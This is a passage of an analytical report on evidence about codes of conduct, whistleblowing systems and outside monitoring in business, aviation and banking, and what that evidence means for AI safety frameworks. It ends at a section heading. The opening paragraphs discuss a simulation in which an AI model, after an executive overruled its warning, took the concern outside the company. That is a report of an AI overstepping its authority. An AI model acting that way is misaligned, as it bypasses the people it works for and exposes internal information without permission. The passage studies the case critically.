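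The simulation shows how a model can behave after an executive overrules its warning. It provides no evidence about how Anthropic or its chief executive would respond to such a warning, because the overruling was part of the scenario. The Bureau's account also does not establish that the instruction to do the right thing caused the leak. Testing that would require running the same scenario with and without the instruction and comparing how often the model went outside the company.

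The case does raise a practical problem for speak-up policies written for employees, which may not specify where an AI agent should take a concern or what it should do if the chief executive says no. Companies increasingly give agents access to internal files, so an agent may be the first to notice a failed test.

### What a vignette leaves out

Researchers have good reasons to use vignettes. McNamara and colleagues first tried interviews, but found that people might not remember their own ethical decisions at work or might be uncomfortable discussing them. It would also be wrong to endanger the public to see who objects. But vignettes measure what people say they would do, and a policy's effect under commercial pressure depends on what they actually do when the ethical choice is expensive.

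In the previous section's calculation, the company delays a launch only if the expected losses from going ahead exceed the cost of delay. Participants responding to a vignette face neither. They can refuse to write cheating software without losing a job, and approve a delay without explaining it to investors. Their answers may show only that they know which response sounds ethical. The managers' experiment included a scale measuring people's tendency to present themselves favourably, and those who scored higher also reported lower intentions to misbehave. The researchers adjusted for this, but the adjustment cannot show how participants would act if they feared losing a promotion.

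Timing also makes a code look more effective than it might be at work. The managers read a single page minutes before answering, but a product manager may have last opened a much longer framework months before a launch.

Vignettes can make a policy look weaker than it is. They give one person a fixed set of facts, so they can't capture how a document might help an organisation find a warning and pass it on, for example by requiring tests and naming who should receive it. A developer who ignores a code in a questionnaire might still benefit from such requirements. The null result for the ACM code therefore doesn't show that safety frameworks are useless.

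A better experiment would vary both the policy and the cost of following it. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to do this for safety decisions at a company. Suppose researchers asked experienced managers to decide whether to delay a launch, gave half of them a written threshold, and told half of them they would lose a real bonus if they delayed. The percentages below are invented.

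| Share who hold the launch | Holding costs nothing | Holding costs a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 60% | 20% |
| Policy with a threshold | 80% | 22% |

An ordinary vignette study would include only the middle column and find that the policy raises holds by 20 points. With money at stake, the policy raises them by only two points. To detect a difference this large between the two effects four times out of five, researchers would need about 180 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 700 in total. More managers than that answered the 2015 survey.

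Recruiting enough people is therefore feasible, but making the stakes realistic is harder. A bonus of a few hundred dollars is far smaller than the tens of millions a delay could cost a company, and participants won't have to keep working with people whose launch they stopped. An AI company could get closer by experimenting on its own reviews. For example, it could randomly choose which minor product reviews display the relevant written rule beside each open finding, then compare how many products change with and without the rule displayed. Major model launches, where the pressure is greatest, are too rare for this method.

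## Surveys and company records from other industries

Employees in real workplaces have a boss, a salary and a deadline, which vignettes leave out. Researchers have surveyed thousands of employees about their companies' codes of conduct, and a few have compared companies' policies with their lawsuits, fines or emissions. But companies choose their own policies, which weakens this evidence. A company with a thorough code may also have honest managers, careful lawyers and plenty of money, and any of these, rather than the code, could explain why its staff behave well.

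### Counting the studies

Kaptein and Schwartz (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, found 79 empirical studies of whether company codes work and sorted them by result.

| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear positive effect | 28 | 35% |
| Weak positive effect | 13 | 16% |
| No significant effect | 26 | 33% |
| Mixed | 11 | 14% |
| Negative effect | 1 | 1% |

About half of the studies found some benefit. Only one, by the Ethics Resource Center in 1994, found a negative effect. In that study, a code worsened employees' view of conduct at work if the company did nothing else to support it, but the effect was positive when the company added training and an ethics office.

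These counts are inexact. A 1987 study by Mathews appears under the weak, null and mixed headings. The positive group includes a 1990 survey in which, according to the review's text, corporate controllers and accountants saw no improvement in behaviour from adopting a code. Counting also treats every study that found no effect as evidence against codes, even though some had too few participants to detect a moderate effect.

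Kaptein and Schwartz gave several reasons for the disagreement. Researchers used the word "code" for anything from a statement of values to a list of specific rules. They also judged codes against very different goals, such as reducing fraud or improving a company's reputation, and a code is more likely to fall short of an ambitious goal. The number of companies in each study ranged from one to hundreds.

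The choice of method probably matters most. Studies of students tended to be less favourable to codes than studies of managers and employees. Questionnaires were generally more favourable than other methods, especially when they asked people how well their own company's code worked. In a 1980 survey, 91% of managers said they were satisfied with their company's code. Since 61% of the studies relied on people's perceptions of practice, the true balance is probably less favourable to codes than the table suggests.

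Only four of the studies used more or less objective data. Mathews compared the codes of 485 American manufacturers with the civil actions that four federal agencies brought against them between 1973 and 1980. Companies with codes did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The main confounder is that a company in legal trouble has an extra reason to adopt a code, which would make codes look less useful than they are.

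A before-and-after comparison avoids part of this problem. When Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport introduced a code, damage to company vehicles fell by 25% within six months. But there was no similar airport to compare it with, and managers who introduce a code may also start paying more attention to vehicle damage. Kaptein, who co-wrote the study, was a director at a consultancy where he had helped more than 40 companies develop codes.

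### How large the difference is

Schell-Busey's (2009) meta-analysis, *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, averaged the sizes of the effects in 36 studies published before 2004 instead of counting the studies' conclusions. To compare results measured on different scales, she divided the difference between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of scores within the groups. The result is called d. A d of 0.2 means that the average person in the group with a code scores better than about 58% of the people without one.

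Some studies asked employees to rate how strongly their company enforced its code or how much top managers supported it, with no separate groups to compare. For these she used r, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. An r of 0.2 is not equivalent to 0.2 on the other measure.

| Comparison | Outcome | Average effect | 95% interval | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code or no code | Individuals' ethical judgements | d = 0.19 | 0.00 to 0.37 | 11 |
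| Code or no code | Individuals' intentions | d = 0.28 | 0.01 to 0.55 | 5 |
| Code or no code | Individuals' behaviour | d = 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 | 8 |
| Code or no code | Company's behaviour | d = 0.17 | 0.04 to 0.31 | 10 |
| Enforcement or none | Individuals' intentions | d = 0.38 | just below 0 to 0.76 | 3 |
| Rated strength of enforcement | Company's behaviour | r = 0.14 | 0.01 to 0.28 | 2 |
| Management support or none | Individuals' intentions | d = 0.01 | −0.18 to 0.19 | 2 |
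| Rated strength of management support | Company's behaviour | r = 0.23 | 0.17 to 0.29 | 5 |

Codes had small positive effects on all four outcomes in the table. Enforcement may have a larger effect on intentions, but three estimates are too few to be sure. The last row, on management support, is the firmest result for anything beyond the code itself, though ratings of that support account for only about 5% of the variation in companies' conduct. Schell-Busey analysed each feature separately, so her figures don't show the effect of a code that a company also enforces and its managers support.

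About 86% of the studies measured conduct by asking people about themselves or their employers, and only about 5% used official records. Employees who like their company may report both that managers support the code and that colleagues behave well, which would produce a correlation even if the code did nothing. In 73% of the studies, researchers compared existing groups instead of assigning people at random.

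In studies that randomly assigned who saw a code, the average effect was 0.49 on people's ethical judgements but only 0.12 on their behaviour, and the true effect on behaviour could easily be zero. Staff at an AI company might likewise agree that a launch is wrong and still go ahead with it. But each average rests on only three estimates, and Schell-Busey warned that comparisons of this kind could produce significant results by chance.

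She also looked for evidence that rewards encourage misconduct. In two samples, both from one researcher's work, participants read that an unethical act would impress top managers, win their colleagues' admiration or lead to promotion. This made no difference to their judgements or intentions, but the promotion was imaginary, so participants lost nothing by turning it down.

Schell-Busey's results support the claim that codes are probably better than nothing, which is weaker than her conclusion that they deserve their central place in policy against corporate crime. Unpublished studies that found no effect could also weaken her results. She calculated that seven more such studies would reduce the figure for company behaviour from 0.17 to 0.10.

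### Existence, enforcement and quality

A 2010 meta-analysis of more than 30 years of research into unethical choices at work looked separately at whether employers had a code of conduct and whether they enforced it. It found no detectable effect from having a code alone, but people who thought their employer enforced its code made fewer unethical choices.

This seems to contradict the small positive effects Schell-Busey found. The discrepancy may be partly because codes had become so common that having one no longer did much to distinguish a company from others. By 2013, about 95% of the largest American companies had one. The same problem affects comparisons between AI developers, because the leading ones have all published some kind of safety framework. Comparing how developers enforce their frameworks would be more informative, but outsiders can rarely observe enforcement.

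The 2010 result doesn't prove that enforcement caused the better conduct. Employees' perceptions of enforcement depend partly on their opinion of management. Enforcement is also more common where managers already take misconduct seriously, and those managers would probably influence their staff even without a code.

Newer research has not settled the matter. A later review covered 100 papers published between mid-2005 and mid-2016. Almost half examined what codes contained, and only 36 dealt mainly with their effects. Most of those 36 reported something positive, but they defined ethical conduct too differently for the reviewers to draw a general estimate. Studies of individual behaviour still relied mainly on surveys of perceptions.

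Researchers have also moved from asking whether a company has a code to asking what kind it has. Kaptein (2009), in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, proposed that five factors besides a code's existence determine its effect on misconduct, including its content. The Institute of Business Ethics' *Quality matters* (2025) supports this emphasis on content, although it measured employees' satisfaction and not misconduct. It compared the codes of 105 companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large companies listed in London, with employees' ratings on the website Glassdoor. Companies whose codes scored higher on the institute's own review framework were rated higher for overall satisfaction, senior management, and culture and values. Ratings for career opportunities and work-life balance showed no such link.

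The institute also reported that having a code was not in itself linked to the ratings. But all 105 companies in its sample had a public code, so they can't be compared with companies that lack one, and the institute's account does not explain how it tested this. Companies with better codes also had higher ratings for pay and benefits, and a better-written code is unlikely to have raised pay. A simpler explanation for the link between code quality and ratings is that well-run companies tend to have better codes, better managers and better pay. The institute says that its methods could not establish causation.

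### Why more reports can be a good sign

Hotline records show more directly how companies treat concerns. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. They found that companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer lawsuits large enough to matter to investors.

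CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives effect sizes from an earlier version of the research. Each is for a company's use of its reporting system being one standard deviation higher, which would move an average company into roughly the top sixth if use followed a bell curve.

| Outcome | Difference with one standard deviation more use |
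|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits in the next year | 3.9% fewer |
| Total settlements in the next year | 8.9% lower |
| Material lawsuits over the next three years | 6.9% fewer |
| Settlements of material lawsuits over the next three years | 20.4% lower |

A company that would otherwise have 100 pending lawsuits would thus have about 96. The difference in settlements for material lawsuits is much larger. Settlements that would otherwise cost $10 million over three years would cost about $8 million.

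A company with more complaints can have less legal trouble because the number of reports depends both on how much goes wrong and on how willing people are to report it. Suppose one company has 100 problems and staff report 70 of them, while another has 60 problems and staff report six. The first company receives almost 12 times as many reports, and its managers are unaware of only 30 problems, compared with 54 at the second. If managers fix the problems they hear about, the first company will have fewer left to end up in court.

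An AI company that says it has received no internal safety complaints hasn't shown that its models are safe. Its staff may have nothing to report, or they may think that reporting is risky or pointless. The number of reports is more informative alongside evidence of what managers did with them. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* explains that Stubben and Welch counted a system as actively used when more employees reported, their reports contained more information and management followed up more often. A company could get more employees to report by advertising its hotline, but that alone wouldn't make managers read the reports.

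Serious misconduct should lead to both more internal reports and more lawsuits, so differences in the severity of companies' problems would work against this result. The quality of management is a more worrying confounder. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower hotlines a clear return on investment* quotes the researchers' finding that companies with weaker governance and internal controls were less likely to use their systems actively. Better governance might produce both more reports and fewer lawsuits, even if the hotline itself had little effect.

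Fast-growing companies also used their reporting systems less. This could be a warning for AI developers, whose staff and revenue have grown very fast, though the study doesn't show whether growth itself discourages reporting. New employees may not know whom to trust, or a young company may not yet have a habit of reporting concerns.

In Security Magazine, Welch wrote that the data came from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of internal whistleblowing systems, which gave the researchers limited access to anonymised reports from 2004 to 2017. NAVEX benefits commercially from the finding that active hotlines save money, so replications with other data would be useful, although nothing suggests that the company influenced the results. Because the data came from NAVEX's clients, the study mainly compares heavy and light users of a reporting system and provides little evidence on whether a company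 should buy one.

The researchers found no evidence that companies with more active internal systems had more whistleblowing reports to regulators. Executives may fear that encouraging staff to speak up inside the company will lead more of them to report outside it, but this doesn't appear to happen, at least in ordinary corporate cases.

### Promises in the chemical industry

Researchers can use emissions data to check whether companies kept a voluntary promise without asking the companies themselves. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later launched Responsible Care, a programme that required members to adopt codes of environmental and safety practice. In its early years, the programme had no explicit sanctions for members that broke the codes.

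King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the toxic emissions that American plants report to the government to compare members of a self-regulation programme with non-members. They found no evidence that the programme had sped up improvement among its members, who improved more slowly than non-members after allowing for differences such as size and industry. They concluded that industry self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

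Membership was not random, which is the main confounder. Large, well-known companies had more to gain from joining, and they may have found further cuts harder for reasons unrelated to the programme. The comparison also measures how quickly companies improved, so it doesn't show that joining made any plant dirtier. Even so, Responsible Care is a close precedent for AI safety frameworks. After a frightening accident, the chemical industry wrote detailed commitments, partly to protect its reputation, and left members to police themselves.

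*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined when such promises do change conduct. It followed American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency had offered lower penalties to companies that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations, and the study tested whether facilities that committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance.

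Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. The main confounders are that facilities chose whether to commit and regulators chose which ones to watch. A regulator might focus on facilities with serious problems, which would tend to hide the benefit of inspection, or on industries that were already improving, which would exaggerate it.

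The finding about threats complicates the earlier calculation of when a company delays a launch, in which a bigger expected penalty always helps. A company that promises to police itself because it fears punishment may mainly want leniency, and may be less likely to intend to keep the promise than one that makes it freely. Most AI developers wrote their first frameworks without an explicit threat of penalties, which is encouraging on this evidence, but they also faced nothing like the inspections that chemical plants do.

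### What factory codes changed

Western companies that buy toys, clothes and shoes often impose codes for working conditions on the factories that make them. The companies also want low prices and fast delivery, so factory managers are under commercial pressure to ignore the codes.

Egels-Zandén (2007) interviewed 108 workers outside Chinese toy factories in 2004, without warning their employers. He found that the factories were not following their customers' codes and were deceiving inspectors, a clear case of decoupling. When he returned to four of the factories five years later, their practice was much closer to the codes. Egels-Zandén (2014) attributed the change to increased monitoring and outside pressure. But four surviving factories are a small sample, and conditions in Chinese industry may have been improving anyway.

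A code may also work for some of the issues it covers and fail for others. Bartley and Egels-Zandén (2015) interviewed union officials at 192 Indonesian factories and studied government inspection records. Codes improved compliance with health and safety standards but had no effect on union rights. The researchers attributed the difference to factors including the cost of each change, whether it threatened managers' control, and whether inspectors could check it as a technical matter.

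An AI company's safety framework contains both kinds of provision. Running a required evaluation is like fitting a fire exit, because outsiders can check that it was done and managers give up little authority by agreeing to it. Giving a safety team the power to stop a launch is more like recognising a union, because managers give up more authority. If the Indonesian pattern holds, the companies with the best testing procedures may still refuse to give testers a veto.

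### Which parts of a programme matter

Enforcement, management support, a reporting system that people use, and outside monitoring all seem to matter more than having a code. They are also harder to fake. A law firm can write a code in a few weeks, but enforcing it sometimes means disciplining a manager who brings in a lot of money.

We can't determine from the studies how much each of these would achieve at a company that adopted it reluctantly. All except outside monitoring may be signs that leaders already care about misconduct. An indifferent chief executive could install the same hotline as a conscientious one and receive far fewer useful reports. Outside monitoring depends less on the company's goodwill, which is a reason to give the environmental and factory studies extra weight despite their small number.

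An experiment by Ford and colleagues (1982), described by Kaptein and Schwartz, shows how a manager's influence can outweigh a written protection. Participants were asked to imagine that their manager had made a large calculation error that made a break-even project look very profitable, and wanted them to sign the false version and destroy the real figures. Some read that the company's code had no provision for this situation, while others read that it gave amnesty to anyone who told the manager's superior the truth. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%. Ford and colleagues concluded that codes are not very effective, but Kaptein and Schwartz objected that the study showed only that the manager had more influence than the code. The two conclusions have much the same practical meaning for a tester whose manager is responsible for a launch date.

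### Misconduct and disputed risk

Some of the misconduct in these studies does resemble a dangerous AI launch. Just over half of the studies in Schell-Busey's analysis concerned acts that harm society, such as false advertising and illegal pollution. In such cases the company may profit while harming others, so acting on a warning can cost it money.

The larger difference is that the AI tester's colleagues can doubt in good faith that her finding matters. If an employee reports that her manager took a kickback, an investigator can look for the payment, and almost everyone will agree that taking it would be wrong. The enforcement that helps deter kickbacks gives the tester's colleagues little reason to reconsider, because they don't believe they are breaking a rule.

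Companies also learn about ordinary misconduct from frequent experience. Stubben and Welch had nearly two million reports, enough to look for small differences in later lawsuits. An AI company might handle only a few warnings of catastrophic harm in a year, too few for such a comparison. Lawsuits and fines are also a poor measure of how well a company handles a danger that has not yet injured anyone.

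Evidence from other industries applies best to the parts of a safety framework that resemble ordinary compliance, such as whether the company ran a required test and sent the results to the named reviewer. Staff can report these failures, auditors can confirm them, and managers can punish them. It is much harder to police a decision that the remaining risk is acceptable, particularly when the chief executive makes it.

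## Compliance programmes that failed or worked outside AI

Official investigators can sometimes trace a single warning from the engineer who raised it to the manager who dismissed it, because they can demand internal emails and question the people involved. Statistics on codes and hotlines don't provide this level of detail. Investigators' accounts of this kind exist for Boeing's 737 MAX airliner and for a sales scandal at the bank Wells Fargo. The third case is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which employers don't handle the safety reports.

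Useful questions in each case are who receives a warning, who can stop the work, what behaviour earns higher pay, and what outsiders can see. Investigators usually study companies after something has gone badly wrong, so the Boeing and Wells Fargo cases can show how a programme fails but not how often programmes fail.

### Warnings about the 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor gave false readings of the angle at which the plane met the air, and software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after collecting about 600,000 pages of records.

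Boeing had written standards that covered the danger. In its hazard assessments, it classed a pilot reaction time of more than 10 seconds as potentially catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and described the result as "catastrophic". At least six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 recorded the test result, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing told the regulator, the airlines or their pilots. Boeing replied that no rule required it to. Its design requirements also prohibited MCAS from interfering with a pilot's recovery from a dive, but MCAS did so in both crashes.

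Engineers also asked the right questions. In 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer raised concerns about faulty sensor data, but colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted them. Another asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague answered that he didn't think so, unless a pilot fighting the software ended up with the plane badly out of trim, which is roughly what happened on both flights. His reply reads more like a misjudgement than a cover-up.

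Three months before that test flight, Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, had approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. He told the committee he hadn't known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted so slowly. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

Boeing also had a channel through which such concerns should have been reported outside the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, authorises some Boeing employees to check designs on its behalf. One of these representatives raised the 2016 concerns about faulty sensor data but did not pass them to the FAA. At least four knew about the slow reaction in the simulator, and the committee found no evidence that any of them reported it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives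 who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting such pressure.

A separate fault shows that a binding rule did not always help. The MAX had an alert meant to warn pilots when the plane's two sensors disagreed. In August 2017, Boeing complained to its software supplier that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft. The alert was part of the design the FAA had approved, so every plane had to have a working one, but a representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 planes without a working alert. Almost two years after that crash, the committee knew of no FAA penalty.

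### What the warnings would have cost

Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines required it to cut at least $1 million from the price of each 737 MAX if the FAA made pilots moving from the previous 737 train in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy another 191, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing's staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, and one of the FAA's representatives agreed.

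Managers also kept a countdown clock in the room where they held technical reviews. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, told the committee that the clock was meant to generate excitement and that "the value of a day" was one of the team's mantras. Boeing gave Teal stock options after the first flight in 2016 to thank him for keeping to the schedule, and the committee does not appear to have found a similar reward for anyone who delayed the plane.

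In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the MAX factory, emailed the head of the 737 programme to say that schedule pressure was damaging quality and that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. They met five weeks later. Pierson testified that he told the manager the military would temporarily halt production over such problems, and that the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Using an estimate from the credit-rating agency Moody's, the committee put Boeing's profit on the MAX at $624–780 million a month at peak production. A week's halt would have postponed about $150–180 million of profit, much of which Boeing could have recovered later.

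Boeing kept increasing production, and the first crash came about three months after the meeting. Pierson had warned about quality in the factory, but the main cause of the crashes was a design that made MCAS depend on one sensor. An airline mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor to the first plane the day before it crashed. Heeding Pierson might have improved how the planes were built without preventing either crash.

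Boeing and the FAA said the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee accepted that some of the representatives' failures to speak up broke no rule. It concluded that the system needed repair because a plane model could comply with the regulations and still crash twice in five months.

### What Boeing's directors received

Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as most large American companies are, have a legal duty to monitor serious risks, called the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. Directors can breach it by making no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them information about such risks, or by setting one up and then knowingly ignoring its warnings. A bad outcome or a poor decision isn't enough to show a breach. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a claim to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products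 had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no process for overseeing food safety.

In September 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders bring a similar claim against Boeing's directors. Drawing on the board's own records, the shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that management had no regular duty to report on it, and that staff complaints about safety had no established route to the directors. They also alleged that the board treated the first crash mainly as a publicity problem. The judge had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, and the case never reached trial.

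In *Boeing*, Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) place the ruling in a series of recent cases in which directors faced possible personal liability after product-safety disasters. JD Supra, a legal publishing site, reports that the board agreed to settle for $237.5 million. Insurers covered the payment, so the directors lost little money. Boeing also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson to hear staff concerns and to add a director with relevant safety experience.

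The same duty applies to the directors of AI companies incorporated in Delaware, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It gives them a reason to set up a way for testers to report to the board, but it doesn't require them to stop a launch. A board that received a tester's evidence, discussed it seriously and approved the release would probably have met its duty, even if the release later caused great harm. Directors owe the duty to the company and its shareholders, so it gives no direct remedy to people injured by a dangerous model.

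### A programme ordered by prosecutors

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to deceive the FAA officials who decided how much training MAX pilots needed. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the department would drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain terms. Boeing had to pay more than $2.5 billion, of which $243.6 million was a criminal fine and most of the rest went to airlines. It also had to strengthen its compliance programme and report its progress to prosecutors. The prosecutors did not appoint an independent monitor, partly because they concluded that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it.

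On January 5, 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Justice Department was due to end, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX flown by Alaska Airlines. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. That May, the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to "design, implement, and enforce" a programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. Boeing said it had honoured the terms.

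Prosecutors could now pursue the original charge. In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another fine and accept an independent monitor, but in December a judge rejected the deal, objecting to how the monitor would be chosen and to the court's limited role. In May 2025 the department and Boeing agreed to a new deal without a guilty plea. Boeing would pay or invest over $1.1 billion, including $455 million for compliance, safety and quality, and would hire a compliance consultant instead of having a monitor. The judge dismissed the case that November, although he said the agreement did too little to hold Boeing accountable.

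The episode suggests that an outside order may not be enough to make a compliance programme work. Boeing faced a pending criminal charge and still, according to prosecutors, did not build the programme it had promised. The expected penalty in the earlier calculation depends on whether the enforcer will impose it, and here the prosecutors' finding of a breach led to another negotiation. But no court tested that finding, and the programme was meant to prevent fraud, so the missing bolts are weak evidence about whether it worked.

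### Wells Fargo enforced its code and kept its targets

Between 2002 and 2016, Wells Fargo's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' consent or under false pretences. The bank had ethics training, a confidential hotline and a code of ethics that prohibited this. It also had sales targets that many staff could not meet honestly. The bank's independent directors published an investigation in April 2017, based on 100 interviews and millions of documents. They found that senior managers called some of the targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to reach them. Staff could earn bonuses and promotion by meeting their targets, and feared losing their jobs if they missed them.

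The bank's investigators had identified the cause by 2004. In an internal memo, they reported that cases of staff gaming the sales system had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004, and that employees felt they could not reach their goals without cheating. They recommended that the bank consider reducing or eliminating the goals, but it kept them for another 12 years.

Wells Fargo's directors found that the human resources, legal and investigations departments tended to handle complaints one at a time. An employee might report a colleague for opening a false account, and the bank might fire the colleague, but few people asked why so many branches had the same problem. The retail bank's risk officer reported to its head, Carrie Tolstedt, who defended the sales model. The company's chief risk officer had little power over Tolstedt's division and mostly had to rely on persuasion.

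Wells Fargo fired about 5,300 employees for sales misconduct between 2011 and early 2016. This complicates the survey finding that enforcement matters more than having a code, because the bank enforced its code thousands of times without removing the pressure to break it. An AI company could similarly discipline a tester for skipping an evaluation while keeping the deadline that left her no time to run it.

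The number of dismissals might have alerted the board, but in May 2015 management told the board's risk committee about only 230 of them. The directors said they learned the full figure in September 2016, when regulators announced $185 million in penalties. The directors had an interest in showing that management had misled them, but the records they cite support much of their account.

Some Wells Fargo employees who used the proper channels also suffered for it. In April 2017 the US Labor Department found that a manager had lost his job after reporting suspected fraud to his superiors and the bank's hotline. It ordered the bank to rehire him and pay him about $5.4 million. Wells Fargo contested the order.

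Wells Fargo ended the sales targets for its branch staff within weeks of the 2016 penalties. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises large American banks, barred it from growing until it improved its governance and risk controls. The restriction lasted until June 2025. It cost the bank more the longer the bank took to satisfy the regulator, whereas a single fine would not have. This may explain why Wells Fargo worked so hard to get it removed. A similar restriction would be a severe penalty for an AI developer, whose value depends heavily on expected growth.

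### Reports that go to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

The FAA created a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. It therefore arranged for NASA, which cannot punish them, to collect the reports starting in 1976. This programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, is open to pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's analysts read the reports, sometimes phone the people who filed them for details, and then remove names and other identifying information.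 They send alerts about urgent hazards to whoever can fix them, and publish many of the reports in a searchable database.

Reporters receive limited immunity. If a person sends NASA a report within 10 days and the FAA learns of the violation from another source, the FAA can still record the violation but will not fine them or suspend their licence. The violation must have been inadvertent, the person must not have committed another in the previous five years, and the immunity does not cover accidents or crimes. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report honest mistakes quickly, but cannot use a report to escape punishment for recklessness.

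NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people trust it. The evidence that it makes flying safer is weaker. An alert might lead an airport to repaint a confusing marking or a publisher to correct a chart, and NASA asks recipients what they did in response. But nobody can compare American aviation with an otherwise identical industry that lacks the system, and better cockpit warning equipment, training and engines also made accidents rarer. As with company hotlines, more reports don't necessarily mean more hazards.

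NASA can't make anyone act on the safety reports it receives. In November 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, an airline captain reported to NASA that the plane's flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The report reached an independent body, and the captain risked little by sending it, but airlines in the United States kept flying the MAX until after the second crash.

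### Listening and deciding

| | Boeing 737 MAX | Wells Fargo | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives a warning | Managers, and employees acting for the FAA | Managers, a hotline and internal investigators | NASA |
| Who can stop the work | Programme leaders and the FAA | The head of the retail bank and her superiors | The FAA, airlines and captains, but not NASA |
| What pay rewards | Keeping to the schedule | Sales | Nothing tied to flights or sales, for NASA's analysts |
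| What outsiders can see | Very little before the crashes | Little before press reports in 2013 | Many reports, without names |

At Boeing and Wells Fargo, the people who could act on a warning were also responsible for the schedule or the sales figures. The people who receive reports through the reporting system have no such commercial goals, which probably explains much of the trust in it. But the system doesn't change who decides how to respond, so a company that copied it would receive more warnings without necessarily acting on them.

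Giving the decision to a regulator helps only if the regulator is willing to use its power. In a draft internal survey cited by the House committee, 49% of the FAA employees who responded believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% said fear of retribution was one reason colleagues didn't report them. FAA managers had also overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. Normalisation of deviance may affect a regulator as easily as a company, and it is harder to notice when the regulator depends on the company's employees for information.

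### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Aviation has agreed safety standards. Regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, which in practice means about once in a billion flight hours. When Boeing's test pilot called a result catastrophic, the word had a technical meaning that an FAA engineer would have recognised. AI developers have no such shared scale. Each largely sets its own thresholds, so the same finding can count as serious at one company and tolerable at another.

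Aviation also has decades of accident data. Investigators can recover flight recorders, establish a cause and look for the same cause elsewhere, which is how regulators connected the two MAX crashes within days. The catastrophic harms that AI safety frameworks mostly address have few or no past cases from which to estimate a probability. That makes internal warnings more valuable, since the company can't wait for an accident to reveal the danger.

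The FAA can offer pilots immunity because it could otherwise take away their licences, but AI testers generally have no licence to lose and have more to fear from their employer. A licensed captain also has the legal authority to refuse to take off, while no AI tester has a similar right to hold back a model.

Even a confidential reporting system would be harder to run in AI than in aviation. When NASA removes an airline pilot's name from a report, thousands of people could have written it. Removing the name may not hide the author at an AI company, where perhaps three people tested a particular safeguard that week. The useful details might also be trade secrets or too dangerous to publish, such as instructions a tester obtained for a biological weapon. The system would probably need to send such reports privately to other developers that might have the same weakness, much as United's warning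 should have reached TWA.

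## Interviews with ethics and safety staff in technology companies

Investigations like the one into the 737 MAX usually follow a disaster, but interviews with technology staff can cover ordinary weeks when someone has found a problem in a nearly finished product. Most of the people in these studies work on "AI ethics" or "responsible AI", which often means checking whether a product treats some groups worse than others, misleads users or produces harmful content. These problems are less dramatic than a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, but the staff who raise them, like a tester who discovers such a model, don't control the launch date.

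### From good intentions to formal reviews

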